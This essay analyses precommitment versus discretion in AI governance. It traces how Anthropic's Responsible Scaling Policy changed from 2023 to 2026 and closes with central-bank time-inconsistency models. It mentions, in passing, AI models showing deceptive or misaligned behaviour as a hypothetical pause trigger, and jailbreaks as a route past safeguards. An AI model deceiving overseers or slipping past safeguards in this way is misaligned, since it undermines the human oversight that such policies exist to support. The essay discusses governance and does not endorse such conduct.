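# Precommitment versus discretion in governing uncertain technological risk

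## The choice between binding oneself in advance and judging each case

Precommitment means deciding now what one will do later and making it hard to do otherwise. Discretion means leaving the decision to the judgment of whoever is responsible when the case arises. A party guest precommits if she gives the host her car keys before her first drink, and keeps her discretion if she holds on to them and decides at midnight whether she is fit to drive. Central banks and food regulators have faced this choice for decades, and the companies that build the most capable AI models have faced it since 2023.

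A company may have to decide whether to release a new AI model without knowing whether the model could talk an untrained person through making a biological weapon. If the model passes most of the quick biology tests, the staff can no longer argue that the risk is low. But they cannot conclude that the risk is high either, because answering questions about pathogens is much easier than producing one. The company can pay for a long laboratory trial, but by the time the results come in, it will have a stronger model to worry about. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, described itself as being in this position and called it a "zone of ambiguity".

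Now suppose that two years earlier the company made a public promise. If one of its models could guide a novice to a weapon of mass destruction, it would not release the model until determined users reliably failed to get that help from it. It would also store the model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run the model) securely enough that a terrorist group would be very unlikely to steal them. That promise settles much of the argument before the meeting starts, because nobody has to debate whether the safeguards are worthwhile. The safeguards may also be ready, because the engineers had two years' notice.

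The staff still have to find out whether the "if" part of the promise is true, and the promise is little help when the tests are inconclusive, because its drafters expected them to give an answer. The drafters also could not have known what kind of model they would be testing. Anthropic recalls that language models were essentially chat interfaces when it wrote its first policy in September 2023. By early 2026 they browsed the web, ran code and operated computers, so a promise about what a chatbot might tell somebody would not cover the actions a model might take by itself.

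### The basic terms

An if-then commitment is a promise that if an AI model shows a named capability, named protections will be in place, and that the developer will delay if they are not. Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea in 2023. Karnofsky (2024) reported significant interest in such commitments among industry leaders and governments, and he later led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy. Parents make an if-then commitment when they agree to put up a stair gate once the baby can crawl. Crawling corresponds to the capability threshold, the level of ability in a model at which an AI developer's commitment takes effect. Sensible parents put the gate up a little early, when the baby starts rocking on her hands and knees. Karnofsky's primer for the Carnegie Endowment, *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), recommends a similar buffer, with protections due when tests suggest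 that the dangerous ability is near.

A threshold for an AI model is harder to write down than one for a baby. The primer's example is the ability to advise a malicious actor well enough to give him a "substantial chance" of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. According to its notes, "substantial" might mean more than 10 percent, and the actor might have a college education, no deep expertise, $50,000 and six months. The notes don't define how much damage counts as catastrophic. Nobody can run the direct test, in which novices would try to make and release the weapon with a model's help, so developers run easier tests and argue from the results.

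Most if-then commitments in AI appear in safety frameworks, documents in which a developer publishes how it intends to assess and reduce catastrophic risks from its models. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have followed, and note that laws in California, New York and the European Union have since built on the idea.

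An escape clause lets a party depart from a commitment under stated conditions. A tenant may sign for a year but keep the right to leave if her employer moves her to another city, which she can prove with a letter from the employer. For AI developers, the Carnegie primer suggests a clause that releases a company from its commitments if somebody who ignores them is close to building more capable models. This condition is harder to verify. Nobody outside a rival laboratory can easily check how close it is, so a company that invokes the clause would rely largely on its own estimate.

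Commitment devices are necessary because of time inconsistency, which economists have modeled formally, mostly in work on central banks. A plan is time-inconsistent if it is best when made but no longer best for the same planner when it is time to carry it out. Suppose a father threatens to cancel a beach trip if his children keep fighting in the back seat. The threat is worth making because it may stop the fight. If the fight continues, however, canceling the trip would ruin his own day too, so he would rather drive on, even though he has learned nothing new since making the threat. If the children are old enough to foresee this, they can keep fighting.

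The father lacks commitment power, which is whatever makes a promise harder to break, such as law, contract, reputation, ownership structure or employees. A non-refundable deposit on a holiday cottage provides more of it than a private resolution, which provides hardly any. Williams and Freund see reputation as a source of commitment power. They think Anthropic's former promise to pause made it harder for the company to release a model without adequate safeguards, because doing so would have drawn public scrutiny and possibly the attention of regulators. The Carnegie Endowment primer is more pessimistic and does not expect voluntary commitments, in the long run, to stop companies from rushing after large commercial opportunities. These views are compatible, because a company that cares about its reputation may still decide that a large enough launch is worth the damage.

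### Ulysses at the mast

The usual picture of self-binding comes from the *Odyssey*. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore him if he begs. The social theorist Jon Elster, who took this story as his emblem, argued in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) against the common-sense view that more options and more knowledge are always better. Ulysses gave up options, while Seneca tells a story in which Julius Caesar gave up knowledge. After winning the civil war, Caesar found letters that possible enemies had written to his rival Pompey and burned them so that he would have no occasion for anger. An AI developer that copied Caesar would be destroying its test results, so Ulysses is the better model here.

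Verbeek (2007) reports Elster's definition of commitment: a person commits herself when she acts now to remove some of the options she would otherwise have later. Verbeek also explains why Elster thinks Ulysses must be tied to the mast and cannot simply resolve to sit still. For Elster, preferring something means choosing it when it is available, so nobody can choose against a preference. People who believe in willpower will find this too strict, but it seems about right as a working assumption about companies, since a board will launch if it prefers to when the day comes.

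Very few companies bind themselves as tightly as Ulysses did. A board that has promised to hold back a model can usually vote to release it the next day, and the promise only makes that vote more costly. The definition of precommitment given at the start is therefore based on making options costly, whereas Elster's is based on removing them.

Comparing a company to Ulysses tied to the mast also obscures the fact that a company consists of many people. In the preface to *Ulysses Unbound*, Elster says that he changed his mind about constitutions after the historian Jens Arup Seip objected that people in politics only ever try to bind others. Elster found this too stark, but closer to the truth than the idea that constitution-making is essentially self-binding. He pointed out that Ulysses also put wax in the rowers' ears. Executives who sign a safety framework likewise bind their successors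 and sales staff. They may also hope that competitors will follow. Anthropic says it wanted its policy to start a "race to the top", in which companies would compete to have stronger safeguards.

### Rules and standards

Lawyers face a version of the same choice between rules and standards. A rule sets out what is required before anyone acts ("no more than 50"), while a standard leaves someone to decide that afterwards ("drive safely"). In *Rules Versus Standards*, the legal economist Louis Kaplow (1992) observed that a rule typically costs more to create, because the lawmaker has to work out the right answer in advance. A standard costs more to use, because every driver has to guess what it requires and every court has to work it out afresh.

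The number of cases then decides a good deal. Let *F* be the extra cost of writing the rule, *a* the cost of applying the rule to one case, *b* the higher cost of applying the standard to one case, and *n* the number of cases. The rule is cheaper when

*F* + *na* < *nb*, that is, when *n* > *F* / (*b* − *a*).

In a hypothetical example, a rule that takes 1,000 extra hours to write and saves four hours per case makes up for the extra time after 250 cases. Traffic police would reach that number quickly, but a developer that releases ten models a year would take 25 years, long after the models the drafters had in mind had gone out of use. Where cases vary a lot, the rule takes even longer to make up for its drafting time, *F*, because *F* grows with every variation the drafters try to provide for.

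*General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) separates how finely a law distinguishes between kinds of conduct from whether somebody fills in its content before or after the conduct. Rules therefore need not be crude, though people often object to them on that ground. A speed limit could vary with the rain, the hour and the weight of the vehicle and still be a rule.

Frontier model releases are rare, and each model differs from the last in ways that matter, so the number of cases seems to favor a standard. Two considerations favor a rule. First, Kaplow himself argues that people are more likely to follow the law when they can easily find out what it requires. Safeguards for a dangerous model take a long time to build, and engineers can have them ready if they know the requirements two years ahead. A standard such as "adequate protections, to be judged at the time" gives them much less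 to plan with. Second, Kaplow's adjudicator judges past conduct from outside, whereas a company that promises to release its models safely, and then decides what "safely" means, judges its own conduct.

A release also involves many decisions. Some come up at every launch, such as who must sign, which tests the staff run and what the company publishes, and guarding the weights is a daily job. Rules are useful for all of these. Whether a particular set of ambiguous biology results amounts to a dangerous ability comes up seldom and never in the same form twice, so it is hard to decide by rule instead of judgment.

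The frameworks of 2024 already differed in how far they bound companies in advance. OpenAI's framework resembled a fixed limit, since it allowed the company to deploy a model only if its risk after safeguards was scored "medium" or below, though someone still had to judge whether a model met that standard. Google DeepMind's framework named the capabilities that would cause concern but left the company to choose the protections case by case.

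### Reasons for binding, and reasons against

One reason to bind oneself in advance is that one's later judgment may be worse. At AI companies, schedules, rivals and money already spent create pressure to launch, which makes an ambiguous result look more reassuring, even to honest people, when the launch is days away. The argument works only where one can predict how the later judgment will be biased, as Ulysses could when he had himself tied to the mast before hearing the Sirens. In the week before a launch, it is not hard to guess that a company's judgment will lean towards release.

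The other reason for binding oneself in advance is that other people will act on the promise, and this reason would hold even if later judgment were perfect. Security teams hire to meet it, employees may join because of it, and competitors and legislators may use it as a model. Anthropic reports that its policy worked as an "internal forcing function" and pushed it to build better filters against dangerous biological content. This is the company's own account, though the filters do exist. For a promise to work this way, the people meant to rely on it have to know about it and believe it. A company that only distrusts its own future judgment could use a private arrangement, such as an undisclosed veto for one officer.

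A drawback of binding oneself in advance is that the decision can't take account of anything learned later, which in AI can be most of what there is to know. The Carnegie primer warned in 2024 that many current tests and safeguards might look ill-conceived after another year or two, and that the worst risks might be ones nobody had thought of. It also judged if-then commitments a poor fit for harms that build up through many small incidents, which people may do better to notice and react to. This drawback matters less for some promises than for others. Strong security for model weights, for example, helps against many threats, probably including some that nobody has yet imagined, so a company risks little by promising it early.

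A commitment may also fail because it was badly drafted, rather than because its drafters could not foresee the future. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines a commitment from 2020 under which companies would pause if AI showed "what looks like" deceptive or misaligned behaviour. It argues that models have since done this or nearly done it, and that companies should therefore pause. The post picks its triggers with hindsight, and "what looks like" would cover a great deal of behaviour. It also concedes that nobody knows which protections would be appropriate, so a company bound by the imagined commitment would know when to pause but not when it could resume. A careful drafter could have spotted that gap in 2020. Williams and Freund describe a subtler fault. If crossing a threshold brings very burdensome duties, a company has an incentive not to declare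 that it has crossed it. Anthropic gave this as a reason for changing its policy.

Some of the trouble in the opening example is of this avoidable kind. The promise could have said what happens when the tests are unclear, for instance that the company will treat the threshold as crossed. Anthropic says it did this in practice. But the Carnegie primer says it will probably never be possible to rule out completely that a model has a dangerous ability, so if any doubt were enough, every release would count as a crossing. The drafters would have to say how much doubt is enough two years before anyone had seen the tests.

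Outsiders also find it hard to tell whether someone wants to abandon a commitment because of new information or worse judgment. In *Ulysses Unbound*, an essay that borrows Elster's title, Pelc (2026) asks how the crew know whether to trust the Ulysses who gave the order or the one now shouting from the mast. They could answer fairly easily, because Circe had already told Ulysses what the song would do to him. A manager who wants to drop an old promise will say that the company knows more now than when it made the promise, which may well be true, but a manager who only wanted to launch would say the same.

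## Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, or RSP, began in September 2023 as a promise to stop if safety work fell behind. In the summary of *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic still called it "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Nine months later the company dropped the commitment. By July 2026 it had published nine versions of the policy and a changelog, so readers can trace how the promise changed.

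### How the promise changed before 2026

The first version consisted largely of rules. It sorted models and safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, listed the controls for each level, and specified in advance the tests that would show when a model had reached a higher level. The board approved those tests. Staff had to repeat the full assessment every three months and use 1 percent of computing power to draw out a model's best performance. They also had to keep a sixfold buffer, so that the tests would trigger while a model was still well short of the dangerous level. Anthropic would pause if a model reached that level before its safeguards did.

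Version 2.0, from October 2024, kept the promise to pause but changed how the company would decide whether it applied. Instead of relying on tests named in advance, staff had to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each capability threshold. Anthropic explains in the changelog to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that fixed tests may miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. Those are good reasons, and the new procedure was stricter in one respect, because staff could no longer wait for a model to fail a test. A written case might also reveal more about a model than a fixed test would, but it left more to the judgment of its reviewers, who had to be willing to reject it.

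The same version lengthened the interval between assessments from three months to six, because the shorter cycle had pushed teams to test often instead of thoroughly. In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic reported that its latest evaluations had finished three days after the three-month deadline and that some had left out basic techniques for getting good answers from a model. Staff had also replaced some placeholder tests without updating the policy, and the tests in one area had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, which is plausible for the three-day delay. But it addressed three of the four partly by changing the policy's text. Each change may have been right, but a company that writes its own rules can always close a gap between the rules and its conduct by changing the rules.

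Some of the changes made the policy stricter. Version 2.0 added a threshold for models that could significantly speed up AI development itself. In March 2025, version 2.1 split that threshold in two and added another for models that could help moderately resourced state weapons programs. But version 2.1 also dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time the company built models at the level below. Anthropic reasoned that dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat levels, but the old commitment had made the company write its next tests before it needed them. Now it only had to reconsider its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

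Version 2.2, on 14 May 2025, narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which required Anthropic to protect its model weights against theft. The standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised" insiders. A revised footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state, so Anthropic no longer had to guard against, for example, a skilled engineer who decided to steal the weights for himself. Anthropic activated ASL-3 for the first time later that month.

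The official explanation in the changelog was that ASL-3 was mainly meant to stop large numbers of novices from getting help with weapons, that a jailbreak (a way of talking a model past its safeguards) is a likelier route to that help than theft, and that only a few employees could steal the weights anyway. Karnofsky has since recalled that some colleagues thought the standard covered technically sophisticated employees with authorized access, and he believes the company could not realistically have met that goal in the time it had. The official explanation may be entirely correct, but a company that can't meet a requirement in time is badly placed to judge whether it needs the requirement.

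### Version 3.0 and the commitments about competitors

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic gave up its promise to pause unilaterally. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) argues that catastrophic risk depends on what all developers do. If one stops to build safeguards while the others carry on, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. The policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry. Most of the stronger protections are industry recommendations, and the company wrote, "We cannot commit to following them unilaterally." It added that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic now publishes its own plans in a roadmap of safety goals and in regular Risk Reports.

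Five weeks later, version 3.1 added that Anthropic might still pause when the policy did not require it to, though any company can do this whether or not its policy mentions it. Anthropic later did so, delaying the start of one large training run by at least six weeks, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post on the November 2026 announcement.

Appendix A of the policy contains what remains of the old promise, in the form of three commitments that depend on competitors.

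The commitment closest to the old one applies when Anthropic is in the lead. If the company has built or will imminently build a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Delay shrinks the lead, so the commitment tends to lapse as Anthropic keeps it. It might still be quite valuable, since a few more months of safety work could matter at that point.

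Another commitment applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic will then match or exceed their overall protection, and delay until it does. A single careless competitor releases Anthropic from this commitment. A writer at Tech Trenches complained that an earlier Anthropic pledge, which applied only if every rival also slowed down, "never has to be kept, because one of them never will." That complaint is slightly too strong here, because a law could force the careless competitor to improve, but without such a law it seems about right.

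The remaining commitment, "general upleveling", covers individual improvements. If a competitor has a much better safeguard against one of the main risks, and Anthropic could install it at similar or lower cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to do at least as well, but does not promise to delay anything meanwhile.

None of these commitments requires a delay when several companies are close together and at least one of them is careless. Anthropic gave this situation as its reason for dropping the unilateral pause, so the omission is deliberate. It may also be the most likely situation. The standards of proof also make a delay less likely, because the commitments to delay don't apply where Anthropic has no clear evidence about its competitors. A more cautious drafter could have made delay the default and required evidence to lift it.

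Anthropic itself judges whether the conditions hold. It acknowledges in the appendix that it will often lack the information and will have to use its best judgment. Karnofsky acknowledges this too, and for the same reason he did not want Anthropic to promise a pause whenever it lacked evidence that others were being careful. He sees the appendix as a way to signal intentions, with small benefits and drawbacks, and thinks solving the coordination problem would take some other mechanism.

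### Who decides that a model is "highly capable"

The two commitments to delay also depend on the phrase "highly capable". A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the policy's threshold for automated research and development (R&D). The company has rewritten that threshold repeatedly. In version 3.0, a model would cross it if it could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. This could have meant doubling either the pace of AI progress or the productivity of researchers, and version 3.1 specified the pace of progress. Anthropic revised the threshold again in version 3.4 and conceded that it "has proven difficult to operationalize."

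There are now two ways to meet it. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The other is a dramatic acceleration of progress, which can be written as follows. Let *r* be the rate of progress that Anthropic observes or expects, *r*₀ the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and *r*₁ the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. The acceleration counts as dramatic only if

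*r* ≥ 2*r*₀ and *r* ≥ 2*r*₁.

It must also be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and likely that the trend will lead to further acceleration. Doubling the pace means making two normal years of progress in one. Because yearly gains multiply, if the normal pace is a ninefold gain in a year, twice that pace is an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

The condition on *r*₁ matters if progress would be slowing down without AI. Suppose progress on some index once ran at 10 points a year and would now have slowed to 5, but AI research assistants have kept it at 10. AI has doubled the pace progress would otherwise have had, but progress is no faster than before, so the model does not cross the threshold. Anthropic's reason is that such a trend may simply continue, while the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway acceleration. The distinction is sensible,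 but applying it requires the company to estimate how fast it would have progressed without AI assistance, which nobody can observe.

Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read the private version and calculated that the company's own figures implied a factor of 1.97. Although that is less than 2, METR thought the public version understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking they had not.

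Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who read the evidence differently and thought that the threshold looked as if it "has already been crossed." Her colleagues' central estimate was a doubling of the pace, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3. Because that range extends both below and above the threshold of 2, the estimate can't settle whether the threshold was crossed.

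On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors, in an amendment to its share-offering prospectus, that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models, not current ones. The day before, it had judged that its newest release, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not qualify. As Zinner points out, Anthropic didn't say in the filing which future models it meant or when it expected them. Whether the commitment for a company in the lead now applies therefore depends on what "imminently" means and on what Anthropic believes about its competitors. The company said it was still "evaluating the implications". Version 3.4 was apparently still in force, since the latest dated entry Zinner found on the policy page was the August report.

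The other thresholds have also changed. In May 2026, version 3.3 redefined the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. Previously, a model had to give significant help towards weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. Now the damage need only be comparable to that of COVID-19, but the model must be able to replace one of the few world-leading specialists a team would otherwise have to recruit. The lower level of damage makes the threshold stricter on the company, while the specialist requirement makes it more lenient, and an outsider would struggle to say which change matters more.

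### Karnofsky's case for the change

Karnofsky began pushing for the rewrite in February 2025, a year before it appeared, so he is defending his own work. He first argues that good commitments are hard to write. When the drafters of a rigid promise misjudge the future, staff end up following the letter of a requirement that no longer makes sense to them. He wants to reduce risk as much as possible relative to the burden on the business. His reason is that he thinks burdensome requirements with modest benefits turn people against safety policies in general, not that he values the business for its own sake.

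Karnofsky also thinks that the designers of the early policies, himself included, misjudged what the evidence would look like. They expected a model to cross a single line, early enough to prevent serious harm but late enough that people would believe the alarm. Instead, Anthropic got stuck in a zone of ambiguity, which he calls the "grey zone". It was still there more than nine months after it activated its ASL-3 protections, despite a well-funded randomized trial. He expects companies to stay in this zone for a long time. A company that paused there would be asking governments to be alarmed by evidence that many experts don't find alarming. He predicts that the company would look deluded and that its competitors would find it easier to recruit staff and raise money.

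Karnofsky also points to the incentive, described by Williams and Freund, not to admit that a model has crossed a threshold. With a unilateral pause at stake, he felt enormous pressure to declare that models lacked the relevant abilities and that safeguards were on schedule, although he doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls. Two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower of its two thresholds for automating AI research, but added that ruling out that threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like."

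The argument about pressure seems to be his strongest, because it would hold even at a company full of conscientious people. But it also supports a different conclusion, since Anthropic could have relieved the same pressure by keeping the pause and letting someone outside the company decide whether a model had crossed the threshold.

The higher thresholds also came with security goals that nobody knew how to reach, generally understood as protecting the model weights from theft by well-resourced states. The company's leadership thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would reach the relevant abilities within two years, but RAND, a research organization, had written that the strongest grade of security was "currently not possible". According to Karnofsky, staff could either try approaches that were unlikely to work or improve security step by step and hope that the requirement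 would not apply soon. The urgency that had driven the work on ASL-3 was gone. He compares this to running five kilometers, which he does faster when he aims for a personal best than when he aims for a world record.

The policy had worked much better when the goal was hard but possible. Making models resistant to jailbreaks on biological and chemical weapons required good filters, but engineers also had to build them into live systems and keep them cheap to run, someone had to rule on customers' requests for exemptions, and partners who offered the models on their own platforms had to run the same protections. Most of these people had other priorities. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have got this far without something very like the RSP, though he is unsure whether the result was worth the effort. He calls the policy's effect on security mixed, because the company hired and built more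 but may have concentrated so much on guarding the weights that it neglected duller improvements.

One early result fits his view of goals. In February 2026 Anthropic set a target of finding jailbreaks by its own methods at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders to find them. The company expressed only "moderate confidence" that it would succeed by January 2027. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it met the target on 6 October 2026. This suggests that people at the company still work hard towards a public goal when missing it would not stop a launch. It doesn't show that the new policy is better, because Anthropic assessed its own success and jailbreaks were also the area where the old policy had worked best.

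Karnofsky thinks the policy always worked this way. In his account, people acted because the leadership had publicly backed a goal and would be embarrassed to miss it, and the threat of a pause added less than outsiders assume. He accepts that embarrassment is a weaker incentive than having to stop training models. The history of ASL-3 can't be used to measure how much weaker, because both incentives were present throughout.

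### The escape clause that Anthropic did not use

Anthropic could have left the promise in place until it needed an exception. METR had proposed a clause for such exceptions when it introduced responsible scaling policies in 2023. Under the clause, a developer might continue scaling in some scenarios if it believed that the risks from other developers' continued scaling were "unacceptably high" and it had "exhausted other avenues for preventing these risks", including an intensive push for regulation. It would have to tell its employees, board and state authorities that it was invoking the clause and that its scaling was "no longer safe". It would also have to make clear that catastrophic risks, including those from its own systems, were immediate, and accept accountability for continuing.

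A chief executive would be unlikely to use such a clause to override the promise just to get through a weak quarter, because invoking it would mean telling governments that the company's own product might contribute to a catastrophe.

Karnofsky gives several reasons for revising the policy instead. Keeping the old text while working towards new goals would have left staff with two incompatible plans. The clause also assumes that a company can tell when its systems have become dangerous and can convince others of it, which he no longer believes. In the grey zone, he expects that an announcement under the clause would alarm nobody, and that other developers would learn from it that they can scrap a safety commitment without consequence once it becomes inconvenient. He thought that revising the policy earlier and explaining why would set a better example than revising it at the last possible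 moment.

His argument is also stronger because Anthropic did not believe in February 2026 that its systems posed immediate catastrophic risks. It therefore could not honestly have made the declaration, and had to either wait or revise its promise.

But the revision also removed the need to make that declaration in its original form, though parts of it survive. The new policy commits Anthropic to acknowledge when it thinks that its models pose significant risks in absolute terms. If it judges the industry-wide risk to be high and defends going ahead partly with a marginal-risk argument (that its own models add little because competitors' models pose the danger anyway), it must describe how it compares with those competitors and what it did to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.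 Anthropic no longer has to exhaust the alternatives first or tell state authorities directly. Karnofsky may be right that such a warning would have little effect, but nobody has tested that prediction.

### The critics' case

Critics of the change, including Mowshowitz and many commenters on LessWrong, objected that a promise doesn't commit its maker to anything if the maker can rewrite it. Karnofsky replied that the rewrite took a year of hard work, so Anthropic can hardly change the policy whenever it likes. He also noted that the company had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

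A year of effort is a substantial burden and probably prevents careless changes, but all of it fell inside the company. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Anthropic must publish the new version on or before the day it takes effect, so the public may get no advance notice. Even a long internal debate therefore gives outsiders little reason to feel secure that the policy will stay the same.

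The critics also said that people had relied on the promise. Karnofsky partly concedes this. He says that a voluntary pause was never among his main goals for these policies, but that it was easy to get the impression Anthropic had bound itself to one, and that the company is responsible for that. The policy's own text gave this impression, since the summary of version 2.2 describes a public commitment not to train or deploy. The company also benefited from this kind of trust. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes as Anthropic's chief executive that many of the thousands of people it recruited joined because of some responsible practice it was known for. He doesn't mention the promise to pause, but it is an obvious example.

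Karnofsky answers that no frontier company would have paused alone for long, so it was better to admit this early than to abandon the promise under pressure. Knowing this helps people who are still deciding whether to work at Anthropic or how to regulate it, but it is less comforting to anyone who had already taken a job there or told a legislature that the industry was willing to stop.

One commenter had expected Anthropic to weaken its commitments and was sadder that Karnofsky seemed to treat the lack of regulation as other people's responsibility. Karnofsky thinks regulators may learn a useful lesson from the change, that they can't leave safety to the companies. He grants that they may instead conclude that the companies' safety recommendations are empty talk.

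The most damaging objection is that Anthropic dropped the promise shortly before it might have had to keep it. Karnofsky does not really dispute this. He thought the last chance to change it could come fairly soon, and he treated that as a reason to hurry. He also says the revision was mainly about learning from design flaws, and was not prompted by a new danger or a recent disappointment about regulation.

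The strength of this defense depends on when Karnofsky learned of the flaws. Nobody knew in 2023 that an expensive trial would leave the question open, so the grey zone was a real discovery. But Karnofsky says he already thought then that security against determined states would be unachievable if powerful AI came quickly. He supported the goal anyway, hoping that the companies would object to anything impossible or that people would eventually find a solution. This part of Anthropic's promise did not become outdated, because at least one of its drafters expected from the start that the company would fail the condition in a plausible future. The drafters could have specified then what should happen in that case.

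The events of November 2026 support both sides. Less than nine months after removing its promise to pause, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated research. The old policy also had a threshold for dramatic acceleration. The definitions differ, but the promise might well have required a pause by the end of the year. Amodei wrote that month that pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", but added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

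Anthropic used forecasts to conclude that it had met the threshold, and announced this before it thought any released model qualified. The announcement is consistent with Karnofsky's prediction that the company would find it easier to be candid once candor no longer required it to pause. But the announcement also came five days after METR published its review, and it appeared in a prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. These circumstances may explain Anthropic's candor equally well.

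## Central banks: why good promises get broken

A government can have good reason to break a good promise even when nobody in it is weak, dishonest or badly informed. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed why. People act today on what they expect the government to do tomorrow, and a government that will be free to choose tomorrow can't control what they expect. This argument changed how economists think about binding governments. Before then, as the economist Stanley Fischer noted in 1988, discretion seemed better than any rule, because a government that liked what the rule recommended could simply do it.

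Suppose it would be best if nobody built houses on a certain flood plain, but if people do build there, the government's best response is to protect them with expensive dams and levees. The government announces that it will never pay for levees. Families who believed this would build elsewhere, but they know that once enough houses stand on the plain, the government will pay for levees rather than let people drown. So they build, and the government pays. The government made the best available choice at every step and still ended up with houses in a bad place and a large bill, both of which a law against building on the plain would have prevented.

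Patents raise the same problem. Once somebody has invented a drug, it would be best to let every factory copy it. But few people would spend money on inventing if governments decided after each invention whether to protect it, so the law promises protection in advance. Kydland and Prescott point out that hardly anyone would seriously propose deciding case by case.

They describe economic planning as a game against rational people, not a game against nature. If the river were the only problem, engineers could sensibly wait and decide each year with the latest measurements, because expecting a levee doesn't change the river. But families look ahead and act on what they expect the engineers to do. The problem can arise even without a conflict of interest. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, stresses that the result holds even in a society of identical households.

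A rule can set different responses to different conditions in advance. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* contrasts such a rule with one that forbids flood relief under all conditions. Kydland and Prescott preferred simple rules, because everyone can see when a policymaker departs from one. They also wanted rule changes to be slow except in emergencies, and suggested that Congress could pass monetary and fiscal rules that took effect only after two years. By contrast, Anthropic can put a new version of its policy into force the day it publishes it.

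### Inflation, step by step

Barro and Gordon (1983) modeled the same problem for central banks in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*. A common version of their model, described below, adds random shocks to the economy.

Workers and firms first agree on wages, using the inflation rate they expect, πᵉ. Then a shock ε hits the economy. It averages zero and has variance σ², so a large σ² means that big surprises are common. The central bank sees the shock and chooses actual inflation, π. Output, measured from its normal level, is

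*y* = π − πᵉ + ε.

If prices rise faster than people expected, wages turn out to be cheap, firms hire more, and output goes up. The bank wants low inflation, but it would also like output to be higher than normal by an amount *k*, perhaps because taxes discourage work. It tries to minimize the loss

*L* = π² + λ(*y* − *k*)²,

where λ is the weight it gives to output. Everybody in the country shares these aims, so the bank has no selfish motive.

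Suppose the bank has full discretion. When it chooses, wages are already settled, so it treats πᵉ as fixed. It raises inflation until the harm from a little more inflation equals the benefit from a little more output, which happens when π = λ(*k* − *y*). Substituting for *y* and solving gives

π = λ(*k* + πᵉ − ε)/(1 + λ).

Workers can do this calculation too. The shock averages zero, so they expect πᵉ = λ(*k* + πᵉ)/(1 + λ), and the only expectation that satisfies this is πᵉ = λ*k*. Putting it back into the bank's choice gives

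π = λ*k* − λε/(1 + λ) and *y* = ε/(1 + λ).

Average inflation is λ*k*, and average output is zero, its normal level. The bank creates inflation every year to push output above normal, but because everyone expects the inflation, average output doesn't rise. The only benefit of discretion is that the bank can cushion shocks, so that only 1/(1 + λ) of each one reaches output.

Now suppose that a law holds inflation at zero. Output simply equals the shock, with no cushion. Squaring and averaging gives the expected loss in each case:

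rule: λ*k*² + λσ²

discretion: λ(1 + λ)*k*² + λσ²/(1 + λ).

The rule is better when

*k*² > σ²/(1 + λ).

Here *k* measures the temptation to inflate and σ² measures the size of the surprises a bank may need to respond to. A bank should commit to a rule when *k* is large and keep its discretion when σ² is large. A larger λ also favors the rule. A country that cares more about output gains more from being able to respond to surprises, but it is also more tempted to inflate, and in this model the second effect is larger.

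If λ = 1 and *k* = 2, inflation under discretion averages 2. When σ² = 4, the loss is 4 + 4 = 8 under the rule and 8 + 2 = 10 under discretion, so the rule is better. When σ² = 12, the loss is 4 + 12 = 16 under the rule and 8 + 6 = 14 under discretion, so discretion is better. The losses are equal at σ² = 8. Knowing only that the bank is tempted is therefore not enough to tell which is better.

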